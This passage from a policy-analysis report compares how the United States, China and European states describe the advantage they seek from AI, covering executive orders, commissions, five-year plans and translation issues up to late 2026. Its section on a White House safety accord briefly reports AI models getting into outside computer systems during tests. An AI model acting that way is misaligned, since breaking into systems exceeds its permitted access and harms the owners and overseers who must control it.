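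Some of the competitive passages that Bareis and Katzenbach quote describe stakes short of decisive advantage, even though they sound like claims of it. Germany's High-Tech Strategy of 2018 declared that "the fast beat the slow". The winners would be those who open new markets early and set their own standards, which is economic advantage framed as a race. The sentence also concerns digitalisation in general and comes from a broad technology strategy, a type of document that Faveri and Bhasin leave out. The Pentagon's AI strategy summary warned that failing to adopt AI would lead to outdated systems, weaker alliances and reduced access to markets. Those losses are serious, but they are gradual and a country could still reverse them.

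They included military texts for the United States but not for China, France or Germany, which could make American expectations look more military than the others. They also chose the four countries because these were leading players, and governments near the front have the most reason to talk about a race. A larger study gives some support to their finding that national aims differ. *Role of the state and responsibility in governing artificial intelligence* (Djeffal, Siewert and Wurster, 2022) compared policies in 22 countries and the European Union and found considerable variation in how governments approach governing AI.

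### Fear and hope

Smaller European states use a milder version of the same story. *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies* (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026) covers 22 documents from 21 European countries, published between September 2017 and February 2020 and totalling 1,068 pages. The researchers coded passages by hand for emotions such as pride, fear and hope, and interviewed three policy experts who had worked on strategies. One member of the research team also sat on three drafting committees over six months.

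They argue that governments pair fear with hope to create urgency. Belgium's strategy opens with "exciting times" and soon warns that the country risks "falling behind". These texts use "leader", "frontrunner" and "vanguard" to appeal to national pride. A European strategy may therefore use "leader" to make readers feel part of a national project, with no theory of power behind the word. The feared losses are mostly economic. Iceland worried about specialists leaving and Spain about insufficient investment, and a country can recover from both.

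The interviews show where some of this language comes from. One adviser recalled a country in which "it was the president who imposed the rhetoric", and others in which the main aim was to avoid missing an industrial revolution or to become a regional hub. Another said the purpose was to secure a political mandate for later action. Three interviews are too few to show how governments usually write strategies, but they are direct evidence that some drafters chose ambitious wording for its effect, though Bucher and colleagues do not claim to know what readers felt.

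They checked their reading with VADER, a computer program that rates each sentence as positive, negative or neutral. Most sentences were neutral or positive, but negative ones recurred in nearly every strategy. Iceland's negative passages came early, Belgium's ran throughout, and Germany's language became more emotional towards the end. VADER was designed for social media posts and works largely from lists of emotional words, so it may rate a neutral sentence about detecting cancer as negative. Its results are therefore better evidence that positive and negative words alternate than that governments were trying to frighten readers.

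### Missing languages and missing documents

Coding documents for themes can show that a theme is common but not how important it is within them. Close reading can show that importance, but the reader may pick unusual passages, and 14 documents from four powerful countries cannot show how common the same narrative is in the rest of the world. Neither method covers documents outside the sample.

Language is one reason for such gaps. Faveri and Bhasin excluded strategies that were not in English. They give the number as 11 in their text, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies that way, including those of Indonesia, Taiwan, Chile, Argentina and Colombia. Taiwan's absence is especially unfortunate because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips and faces a military threat from China. Bucher and colleagues included some of the missing European countries, among them Austria,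 Czechia, Iceland and Cyprus, using machine translation for Cyprus. For countries such as China and Russia, most foreign coders depend on a translator's choice between words like "leading", "advanced" and "dominant".

The missing languages probably do not change the main result, that most civil AI strategies do not name national security as a goal. Even in the extreme case where each of the 20 countries had one strategy and all of them named this goal, the total would rise from 15 of 74 to 35 of 94, or 37%. If the ten strategies that Faveri and Bhasin could not obtain also named it, the total would be 45 of 104, or 43%.

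The exclusion of security documents matters more, because no such calculation can correct it. Canada's *Defence Industrial Strategy* of February 2026 discusses AI throughout, but a sample limited to documents entirely about AI would leave it out. The 15 strategies are also an imprecise measure of military interest, since the code combines national security with law and order, which includes policing. Researchers at George Mason University looked beyond national strategies, at plans by individual departments and organisations in 38 countries. They used a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. It produced five topics, including data and governance, which appeared in the documents of 30 countries. This method can cover far more text than a human coder, but a shared vocabulary of data and governance is little guide to what a general staff hopes to do with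 AI.

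## What advantage does the United States say it seeks from AI?

Since 2019, two presidents and two commissions created by Congress have explained why the United States should lead in AI. They usually spoke of "leadership" until January 2025, when "dominance" became the usual word. Their accounts of how the country would benefit changed much less. Most describe an economic advantage, involving markets, technical standards, electricity and the use of AI at work. The military gains they describe are mostly incremental, though in 2024 one commission came close to promising a decisive advantage in one of its recommendations.

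### Leadership, 2019 to 2024

In February 2019 Trump signed *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order that called continued leadership "of paramount importance" to economic and national security. The advantage he had in mind was mainly economic. He told agencies to prioritize AI research in their budgets, open federal data and computers to researchers, and train workers. He also wanted to open foreign markets to American AI firms while keeping critical technology away from adversaries. The order provided no new money. It treats the United States as already first and does not describe what would happen to a country that came second.

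The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was far more alarmed. Congress set it up in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade, and it urged the United States to win the competition. But it doubted that the competition had a finish line. It wrote that the race was "not like the space race to the moon", and it borrowed Thomas Edison's description of electricity as a "field of fields" to convey how widely AI would reach.

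The commissioners wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. These targets suit a contest that goes on indefinitely. A two-generation lead is an incremental advantage, since it lasts only until the rival advances and a country has to renew it every few years, although the commissioners' tone suggests something larger. The report was advice that neither the President nor Congress had to follow, but Congress later wrote several of its proposals into law.

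Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which grew out of his 2023 order on AI safety, bound agencies. Biden called AI "an era-defining technology" and noted that recent advances had come mostly from outside government. He told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt it faster, under rules on safety and rights. If they moved too slowly, he warned, the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors", a loss that a state can usually reverse. He also wanted officials to attract foreign AI specialists, protect American laboratories from spies and assess how the country's private AI industry compared with its competitors. He expected incremental gains in military and intelligence work, supported by an economic lead that private companies had built.

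A month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security, made a much more ambitious proposal. Its leading recommendation in 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to what most people call superintelligence. Congress would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies multi-year contracts. The Defense Department would also give the industry's supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders before any others.

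The commissioners' proposal, which was only advice to Congress, referred to "acquiring" AGI. The word suggests that a state either has AGI or lacks it, as with the atomic bomb in 1945, and that a race for it would have a winner. The commissioners did not explain what the winner could do with AGI or how long other countries would have to go without it. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb only four years after the first American test. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, which is a smaller claim than lasting supremacy. The proposal therefore implies a decisive advantage without quite stating one.

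### Dominance, 2025

In January 2025, Trump signed an executive order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He listed the purposes as human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Competitiveness would be an odd goal if he expected dominance to leave no competitors. The order mainly cleared away Biden's policies and commissioned the Action Plan, and Trump did not explain in the order how the United States would achieve dominance.

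*Winning the Race*, the plan published in July 2025, opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". His advisers then wrote that the United States and its allies must win this race just as America won the space race, a comparison the 2021 commission had rejected. They also wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem would gain "broad economic and military benefits". On AI.Gov, the White House softened "military" to "security".

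The rest of the plan recommends more than 90 actions on innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It says the bottleneck is the "limited and slow adoption" of AI, especially in large, established organisations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or tools. This is very close to Ding's view of what decides the rivalry between great powers. The plan also says that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in some areas of business and in academic research.

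America's AI Action Plan says that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly built out its grid, and that "America's path to AI dominance" depends on reversing that trend. The plan also has a short passage on interpretability and control, which is about safety more than advantage.

Trump signed two related orders on the day the plan appeared. One speeds up permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The other, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), tells the Commerce Department to set up an export programme in which groups of companies assemble complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers, and federal agencies help with the financing. Trump's stated aim was to make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.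 The programme competes for customers, whom the losing side can win back with a cheaper or better product.

In November 2025 Trump took up the Manhattan Project comparison. His order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), published in the Federal Register, says the country is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and needs an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, train models on those data and use AI agents to speed up research. The priority fields include nuclear energy, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors. The order does not ask for AGI. The intelligence-explosion argument also relies on automated research, but the research has to be about AI itself, and only the semiconductor work comes close to that.

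The National Security Strategy, which the White House released in early December 2025, is the broadest statement of what the administration wants from the world. One aim is for American technology and standards, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing, to "drive the world forward". The strategy lists AI, along with autonomous systems and quantum computing, among the technologies that will "decide the future of military power", but the same passage calls only for research to preserve and extend existing advantages. The strategy also describes American economic and technological preeminence as the surest way to deter a large war. Deterrence assumes an opponent that can still fight, so this aim falls short of the disarming power that the dominance doctrine predicts.

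Elsewhere, in a passage that bears directly on the word "dominance", the strategy argues for preserving a balance of power and says the United States "rejects the ill-fated concept of global domination for itself". The passage is about foreign policy as a whole and may not have been written with AI in mind. Even so, officials who expected AI to give their country control over every rival would have had good reason to leave that sentence out.

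Later that month Trump signed an order against state AI laws that he considered too burdensome. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he predicted that AI leadership would bring "dominance across many domains" and described a race with adversaries for "supremacy". To win it, he proposed sparing companies from following many different state laws. A single set of light rules would help a software firm sell in fifty states, but it is hard to see how that alone would produce supremacy over China.

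### The June 2026 order

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with a striking ability to find security flaws in software. This ability worried the Trump administration. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street's chief executives to an urgent meeting, and that officials drafted an order on vetting such models. The White House arranged a signing ceremony for 21 May, then cancelled it because Trump disliked the text. He told reporters that America was leading China and everyone else, and that he would do nothing to "get in the way of that lead".

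On 2 June Trump signed an order on the same subject without a ceremony. It was not immediately clear how much the order differed from the version he had refused. The government would get up to thirty days with a new model, less time than some in the industry had expected.

The final order concerns cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to these models for up to thirty days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. The order also tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs to software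 flaws. The White House expressly ruled out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

This gives defenders a few weeks' head start to find and repair flaws before attackers have models of similar strength. The head start is worth little if the repairs are not in place by then. The advantage is incremental, although Trump justified the programme as a way to increase "our global AI dominance". The Congressional Research Service notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

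Trump's worry in May could suggest that he thinks even a few weeks might be decisive. But a delay before release affects the two kinds of lead differently. On the intelligence-explosion argument, the lead lies in what a laboratory can do internally, and its researchers can keep using a model while officials test it. A delay hurts a commercial lead more, because the company cannot sell the model in the meantime. If the cancelled text also dealt with checks before release, Trump's objection makes more sense as a defence of the industry's market position, though he may have had no particular theory in mind.

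### What "Super Intelligence" means in federal usage

The September 2026 renaming order gives little support to the view that the US government expects machines to surpass people, because it keeps the existing, very broad legal definition of AI under the new name. At first glance, though, the order seems to be the strongest evidence for that view.

Trump made some claims about capability in the order's preamble, which Giella quotes at length. He wrote that today's best systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence" and that they "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", and he expected them to keep improving. He also said they exceed earlier expectations, but those date from about 1955, when the computer scientist John McCarthy used the term "artificial intelligence" in a proposal for a research workshop. Exceeding those expectations is a much lower bar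 than exceeding human beings. "Amplify" also suggests a tool that makes people more productive, and Trump gave no date or test for anything beyond that.

The way Trump chose the name gives little reason to read it as a forecast. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he tried out the idea at the United Nations, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, and the order cites no other consultation.

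The legal definition may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, sixty days to draft a definition for Congress and to consider whether it should replace the existing one. That period ended on 28 November. In *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), the law firm Wiley looked for clues in Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council six days before the order. He spoke of economic growth, scientific discovery and national competitiveness, and warned against new international bodies that might constrain innovation. These are the same economic themes as in the Action Plan, although AI has been renamed.

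Politicians do not all use the term in the same way. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models near or above a high level of ability. Giella also reports that on 4 December Trump called the technology super, perhaps at times "too super", and said it needed some care. He was plainly talking about what AI can do, which the order's definition does not specify.

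The renaming also makes it harder to compare American documents over time. The State Department now describes Pax Silica, an initiative to strengthen the AI supply chain, as its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence", although the same web page still uses "AI" four times. A count of mentions of superintelligence in federal papers would rise sharply after September 2026, mostly because of changes in wording like this one.

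### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump signed the renaming order on the same day as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six AI companies. The signatories were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. They acted after a run of incidents in which AI models had got into outside computer systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

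1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its potential for cyber, biological and chemical harm, and keep it from hacking into systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the teams and the auditors.

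The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". According to the text, Congress or regulators might eventually turn the measures into law.

The accord contains little about rivals, which is unusual among American documents on AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) quotes the signatories' statement that each company should develop its technology "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public". Nvidia's Jensen Huang said at the White House that safety is how a company earns trust. On this view, controls help AI spread because they make customers more willing to use it. That fits an economic advantage,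 but companies naturally describe safety in terms of their customers, and the accord is better evidence of their thinking than of the government's.

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", a task force meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). The phrase "continues to lead" repeats the theme of the 2019 order almost unchanged. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) names the task force's leaders as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Trump said the group would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

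The task force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to finish its work. Its members disagree about regulation. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, support some oversight, while the adviser David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael worry that rules would slow development or reduce competition. Scott Kupor, whom Curi describes as a co-chair, denied any split over the goal and said "we need to win". He did not define winning, but said the group's instructions were to avoid bottlenecks and to stay ahead while finding a safe path. Those instructions fit a continuing competition better than a single victory, because a country has to keep working to stay ahead.

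### Does Washington expect a decisive advantage?

Readers who think the United States seeks a winner-takes-all lead in AI can point to more than the word "dominance". Trump has demanded an unchallenged lead, described a race for supremacy and compared a federal AI programme with the Manhattan Project. His administration wants fewer rules, more data centres and more electricity, as a government would if it believed that the first laboratory to automate AI research would win everything. Controls on chip exports to China would fit the same belief.

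The documents' authority over the government varies widely, though, and the one that comes closest to a decisive claim has the least.

| Document | Standing | Advantage it mainly describes |
|---|---|---|
| Order on AI leadership, February 2019 | Binds agencies | Economic |
| National Security Commission on AI, March 2021 | Advice to the President and Congress | Economic, with incremental military gains |
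| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Binds agencies | Incremental |
| US-China Commission, November 2024 | Advice to Congress | Decisive by implication |
| Order on removing barriers, January 2025 | Binds agencies | "Dominance", with no mechanism |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Official policy, written as recommendations to agencies | Economic |
| AI export order, July 2025 | Binds agencies | Economic |
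| Genesis Mission order, November 2025 | Binds agencies, chiefly the Energy Department | Economic, through faster science |
| National Security Strategy, December 2025 | Official policy without direct legal force | Economic, with incremental military gains |
| Order on state AI laws, December 2025 | Binds federal agencies | Economic |
| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Binds agencies; voluntary for companies | Incremental |
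| Renaming order, September 2026 | Binds agencies | None specified |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary pledge by companies | Economic, through trust |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Will advise the President | Continued leadership |

The mechanisms in the official documents fit poorly with the reading that the United States seeks a decisive advantage. Exports are the clearest case, since a state that expected to dictate terms to everyone else would keep its best systems at home. Trump's export order justifies the sales as a way to keep foreign buyers from turning to China and other adversaries. A defender of the decisive reading could reasonably argue that export income pays for the next generation of models and that customers who depend on American technology are easier to pressure, but the order does not justify the sales that way. Standards also fit the reading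 poorly, because they are valuable only while many other countries keep building and buying compatible products.

The energy programme is compatible with either theory, because training a more powerful model and running ordinary models for millions of customers both take a great deal of electricity. Timing helps somewhat to separate the theories. New power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and a nuclear plant can take more than a decade, so much of the programme would arrive too late to help win a race that ends in 2028. Faster permits for data centres fit a short race better. The administration is pursuing both new power supply and faster permits, which makes sense if it expects AI to need more electricity for decades.

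The Action Plan's emphasis on adoption is the strongest evidence against the view that the United States expects one laboratory's breakthrough to settle the contest. The Action Plan identifies slow uptake in large organisations as the bottleneck, and slow uptake would hardly matter if a single breakthrough were decisive.

The official documents also don't identify a level of capability beyond which rivals could no longer catch up, or explain how the government would gain control of the systems that gave it the lead. A plan for decisive advantage would need both. The Manhattan Project's bombs belonged to the state from the start, but private companies own the leading AI models, and under the June order they can decline to show them to officials. The government may have secret plans, and Biden's memorandum did have a classified annex. But the public record describes a country that wants to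 stay ahead, sell widely and improve its defences.

Helberg, the commissioner who linked early technological leads to the balance of power, joined the Trump administration in 2025 as an under secretary of state. His best-known project there is Pax Silica, an agreement among partner countries to secure AI supply chains, including minerals, chips and factories.

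## What advantage does China say it seeks from AI?

China published its national AI strategy, the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, in July 2017, a year and a half before Trump signed his first order on AI. American presidents have written about defending a lead in AI, while the Chinese plan admitted that the country trailed developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. Most of what China's leaders have published since describes an economic advantage, which they increasingly measure by how many people and firms use AI. Foreign analysts disagree about whether Beijing is also trying to reach AGI before the United States.

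### The 2017 plan

The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition". It argued that developed countries had already made AI a major strategy for competitiveness and national security, so China had to plan ahead to hold the "strategic initiative". With Chinese growth slowing, it also called AI "a new engine of economic development". It expected AI to improve medical care, pensions and courts as the population aged, and to track the public's mood so that officials could react early and keep society stable.

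The targets came in three steps.

| By | Standing China should reach | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the world's advanced level | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
| 2030 | World-leading overall | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

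A trillion yuan was worth about US$150 billion in 2017. The core industry would have to grow by about 21% a year for ten years to get from the first target of 150 billion yuan to the last of 1 trillion. The last column shows that the State Council expected the related industries to be ten times the size of the core by 2030, so most of the money would come from factories, farms, banks and hospitals that use AI. This emphasis on using AI is close to Ding's theory of how countries rise, although the officials also wanted Chinese companies to lead the AI industry itself.

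None of these targets implies a final winner, because several countries can be world-leading at once. The State Council did not predict what would happen to countries that fell short. Military use was one of six main tasks, under which the State Council wanted AI to support command decisions, war games and equipment, which are incremental gains.

### Wording that changes in translation

The State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) sets the goal that by 2030 China will become "the world's primary AI innovation center", in the English translation by a team of China specialists. The word translated as "primary", 主要, can also mean "major", and Chinese has no articles, so "a major world centre for AI innovation" is an equally good translation. That wording would leave room for other countries to be major centres too. The stronger reading, "primary", gets some support from a line slightly further down,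 where the State Council hopes to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology.

The translation "leapfrog development" is more misleading, because in English it sounds like a plan to jump past the United States. The Chinese phrase, 跨越式发展, is a stock term in development planning that means advancing in great strides and skipping stages. A country that adopts mobile phones without first laying landlines everywhere has done this, regardless of who its rivals are. The 2017 text uses the phrase to describe the country's overall competitiveness, which fits well with seeking an economic advantage.

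The translation can also be weaker than the original. In the English version, the State Council wrote that developed countries were trying to "seize the initiative" in technological competition. The Chinese phrase, 掌握主导权, is closer to holding the dominant or leading role. Although the sentence describes other countries' aims, it suggests that Chinese officials already saw a contest over who would be in charge.

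### General AI, 2023

On 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo, the Communist Party's body of 24 senior leaders, told officials to "attach importance" to developing 通用人工智能, build an "innovation ecosystem" for it and guard against risks. Heide explains in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* that translators render this term as "artificial general intelligence", "general artificial intelligence" or "general-purpose artificial intelligence", depending on context. The first means AGI, while the last could describe ChatGPT as it was in 2023.

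The South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported that the Politburo wanted China to pay attention to "the development of AGI", and described AGI as a more powerful version of current AI. The state-run Economic Daily defined AGI as a system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". That definition does not compare the system with human ability, and a good chatbot arguably meets part of it.

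The setting also supports the modest reading. The meeting was about the economy, and in the official account quoted in ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK's S&T Policy Renaissance*, the leaders discussed technology in terms of industrial modernisation, self-reliance and electric vehicles. In the following weeks Beijing's city government announced subsidies, shared computing power and data for companies training large models, and called the need for computing power "urgent". Heide reads these steps as a clear shift towards the approach of companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. That interpretation seems right, so the Politburo's sentence is mainly evidence that China wanted to catch up in LLMs.

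The term had already appeared in 2017, when the State Council used the same six characters in a list of basic research topics, in a phrase about mathematical models that learn from data. The English translators wrote "common AI" there, which was reasonable because the phrase was probably about general-purpose methods. But a search of the English texts for "general" AI will miss the 2017 use and find the 2023 one, so keyword counts based on translations can be unreliable.

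### Xi's speech and the security white paper, 2025

In April 2025, the Politburo held its first study session on AI since 2018. According to the state media account, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十次集体学习时强调*, Xi Jinping acknowledged weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies and asked officials to face the gap and redouble their efforts. He wanted China to concentrate its resources on high-end chips and basic software, and he stressed practical applications. He also explained what China would need to seize the initiative and win an advantage (优势) in AI.

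CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, opens with a summary stating that Xi wants China to achieve "superiority". The Chinese term, 优势, is usually translated as "advantage", as in the translation of the State Council's 2017 plan, which refers to China's "unique advantage" in data, demand and open markets. "Superiority" is a possible translation, but it makes an ordinary planning phrase sound military.

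A month later the government published a white paper, *China's National Security in the New Era*. It sets out the Party's "holistic" idea of security, which covers politics, the economy, food and technology as well as the armed forces, so AI is one subject among many. The Party treats development and security as goals that support each other. On that view, dependence on foreign chips is a security problem even when war is unlikely, and the security aim is resilience, which doesn't require being ahead of other countries.

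### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* instructed ministries and provincial governments to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. It calls for the "penetration rate" of smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to have fully entered the stage of an intelligent economy and society by 2035.

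These are the clearest adoption targets in any major power's documents, but what they measure is vague. They combine devices and agents in one figure, and the State Council's examples of devices include AI-equipped phones, connected cars and wearables. Millions of people buying new phones could therefore raise the rate substantially without any of the reorganisation of factory work that matters in Ding's theory.

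The officials also described AI as "an international public good" and promised to support open-source models and help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. This is partly diplomacy, and open models win users for Chinese companies. Still, sharing the technology is hard to reconcile with hoping for a decisive advantage. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post observed that the directive "stops short of pursuing artificial general intelligence". The State Council asked researchers to explore several technical paths and new model architectures rather than rely on making today's models ever larger.

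### The 15th Five-Year Plan

China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, on 12 March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a forum of specialists, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from 6 in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, who had helped to translate the 2017 plan, argued that AI had gone from one priority among many to the "organizing logic" of industrial policy. Much of this change is due to timing, since the 2021 plan predates ChatGPT and the American restrictions on chip exports.

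Several provisions aim to spread the use of AI and waste less computing power. Kendra Schaefer, another member of the forum, cites an estimate that China uses about 28% of its cloud capacity, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. The gap exists because many state firms and agencies run their own small data centres instead of using the big cloud companies, and these centres compete for scarce chips and use them less efficiently. The planners want a national network that sends work to whichever centre has room. Ben Murphy of CSET says companies often fail to pick up discoveries made in state universities and institutes, which produce a larger share of discoveries in China than in the United States. The planners therefore want to give companies more say in national research.

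The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* likewise concludes that Beijing treats AI as a general-purpose technology and is not focusing only on the frontier. But planners have not given up on the frontier. They are considering very large computing clusters, which companies need to train the most capable models, and they want "decisive breakthroughs" in key technologies. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that China has promised "extraordinary measures" to become a global leader. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, recalled that five years earlier policymakers had mainly worried about falling too far behind the United States. Many researchers now found the tone confident. Janes reports that the plan's military priority is "intelligentised" warfare.

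The draft contains one short passage on AGI. According to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), it proposed to "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence", alongside work on agents, robots and models that handle images and sound. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls this the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The 2017 wording complicates that claim, but the term had acquired its modern meaning by 2026, and Xinhua itself used "artificial general intelligence" in English.

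"Explore" is a weak verb in Chinese planning. The State Council's AI Plus directive uses it for things such as services that mix human staff with machines. Chinese officials write "accelerate" for work they want done quickly, and Chorzempa notes that the new plan does so in point after point. The AGI line has no date or sum of money attached, unlike the targets the State Council set for device adoption in 2025 and for the size of the industry in 2017.

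### From catching up to spreading AI

China's 2017 targets were for its world rank in AI and the size of its AI industry, while its 2025 targets are for how widely people use the technology. The emphasis changed, but officials kept both aims from 2017 to 2026. The 2017 plan already had long passages on smart farms, courts and hospitals, and in 2025 Xi was still asking the country to acknowledge that it was behind in chips.

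American export controls make it more urgent for China to catch up in chips, and they also give it reason to get more out of the chips it already has. Some of its interest in adoption may therefore be a response to scarcity. This matters for the dispute about AGI, because a government without enough chips to race would publish much the same plans as one that did not want to race.

### Is China racing to AGI?

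Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that China is not in an AI race, at least not in the sense common in Washington. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They largely agree, and find it "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing at all. China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and neither country has the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons.

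They also argue that American technology companies have a motive to exaggerate the threat from China. These companies do much of the lobbying on AI competition, know more about AI than officials do, and gain from policies designed for a race. Past industries with similar advantages have exaggerated foreign threats. But some of the people making these claims probably believe them, and a company can profit from a true claim. The argument is a reason to check American statements about China against Chinese sources, but it doesn't establish what those sources will show.

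Johanna Costigan writes in the DigiChina forum that the American debate about AGI mostly follows what the laboratories announce, whereas Chinese officials have given companies their cues through slogans such as "AI+" and "technological self-reliance". Chinese companies have worked on upgrading industries and making efficient use of limited computing power. She finds official signals about AGI sparse, but considers their existence as significant as their scarcity.

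Some Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established firms explicitly aiming for superintelligence, and cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, that AGI is now the company's primary objective. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also described AGI as his company's goal. These statements contradict any claim that only Americans talk about AGI, but they do not show what the Chinese government wants, just as Sam Altman's predictions do not show what the White House wants.

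However, Chinese companies do depend more on the state. Triolo writes that banks aim to increase lending to innovative firms by about 30%, and that planners support the purchase and leasing of computing power. If the state pays for the chips and loans of a company whose stated aim is AGI, it is supporting work on AGI, whatever its own documents emphasise. This is a good argument that China has AGI programmes, but showing that the country is in a race would also require evidence that its leaders care about being first.

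Official language offers a little of that evidence. Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between the Chinese plan and America's AI Action Plan. The Chinese planners use military metaphors such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and write of winning the strategic initiative in "fierce international competition". Chorzempa also warns against simply contrasting Americans racing to AGI with Chinese firms spreading open models. But the metaphors apply to technology in general, and, as the American documents show, race framing reveals little about the kind of advantage a government expects.

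Reports of changing attitudes are harder to assess. Rendall and colleagues cite, as a contrary view, an October 2025 NBC News report whose headline described China as "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". "China" here could mean company executives, academics or officials. If officials are taking part, what they discuss matters, since a government may want to build superintelligence first or may fear losing control of it. The Politburo had already mentioned development and risk together in its 2023 sentence.

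Public documents also cannot rule out a secret programme, because a government that had one would still publish plans for civilian uses such as smart farms. However, the largest training projects need so many chips and so much electricity that they would be difficult to hide completely.

Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, and the government wants to keep that option open, but its targets with dates and percentages are for AI adoption. No Chinese document described here claims that whoever reaches AGI first will stay ahead for good. The US-China Commission's 2024 proposal, which aimed at "acquiring" AGI, came closer to that idea than anything Beijing has published.

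### A Chinese reading of "Super Intelligence"

Each side also draws conclusions from the other's vocabulary. In *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* (From "Artificial Intelligence" to "Superintelligence"), a commentary carried by the Chinese portal Sina on 15 October, Mei Yang (2026) treats Trump's renaming of AI as a serious strategic move. Mei accepts that today's models are still far from superintelligence in the strict sense, but reads the new name as a signal to Americans and foreign rivals that AI has moved out of ordinary industrial competition and become a national strategic project.

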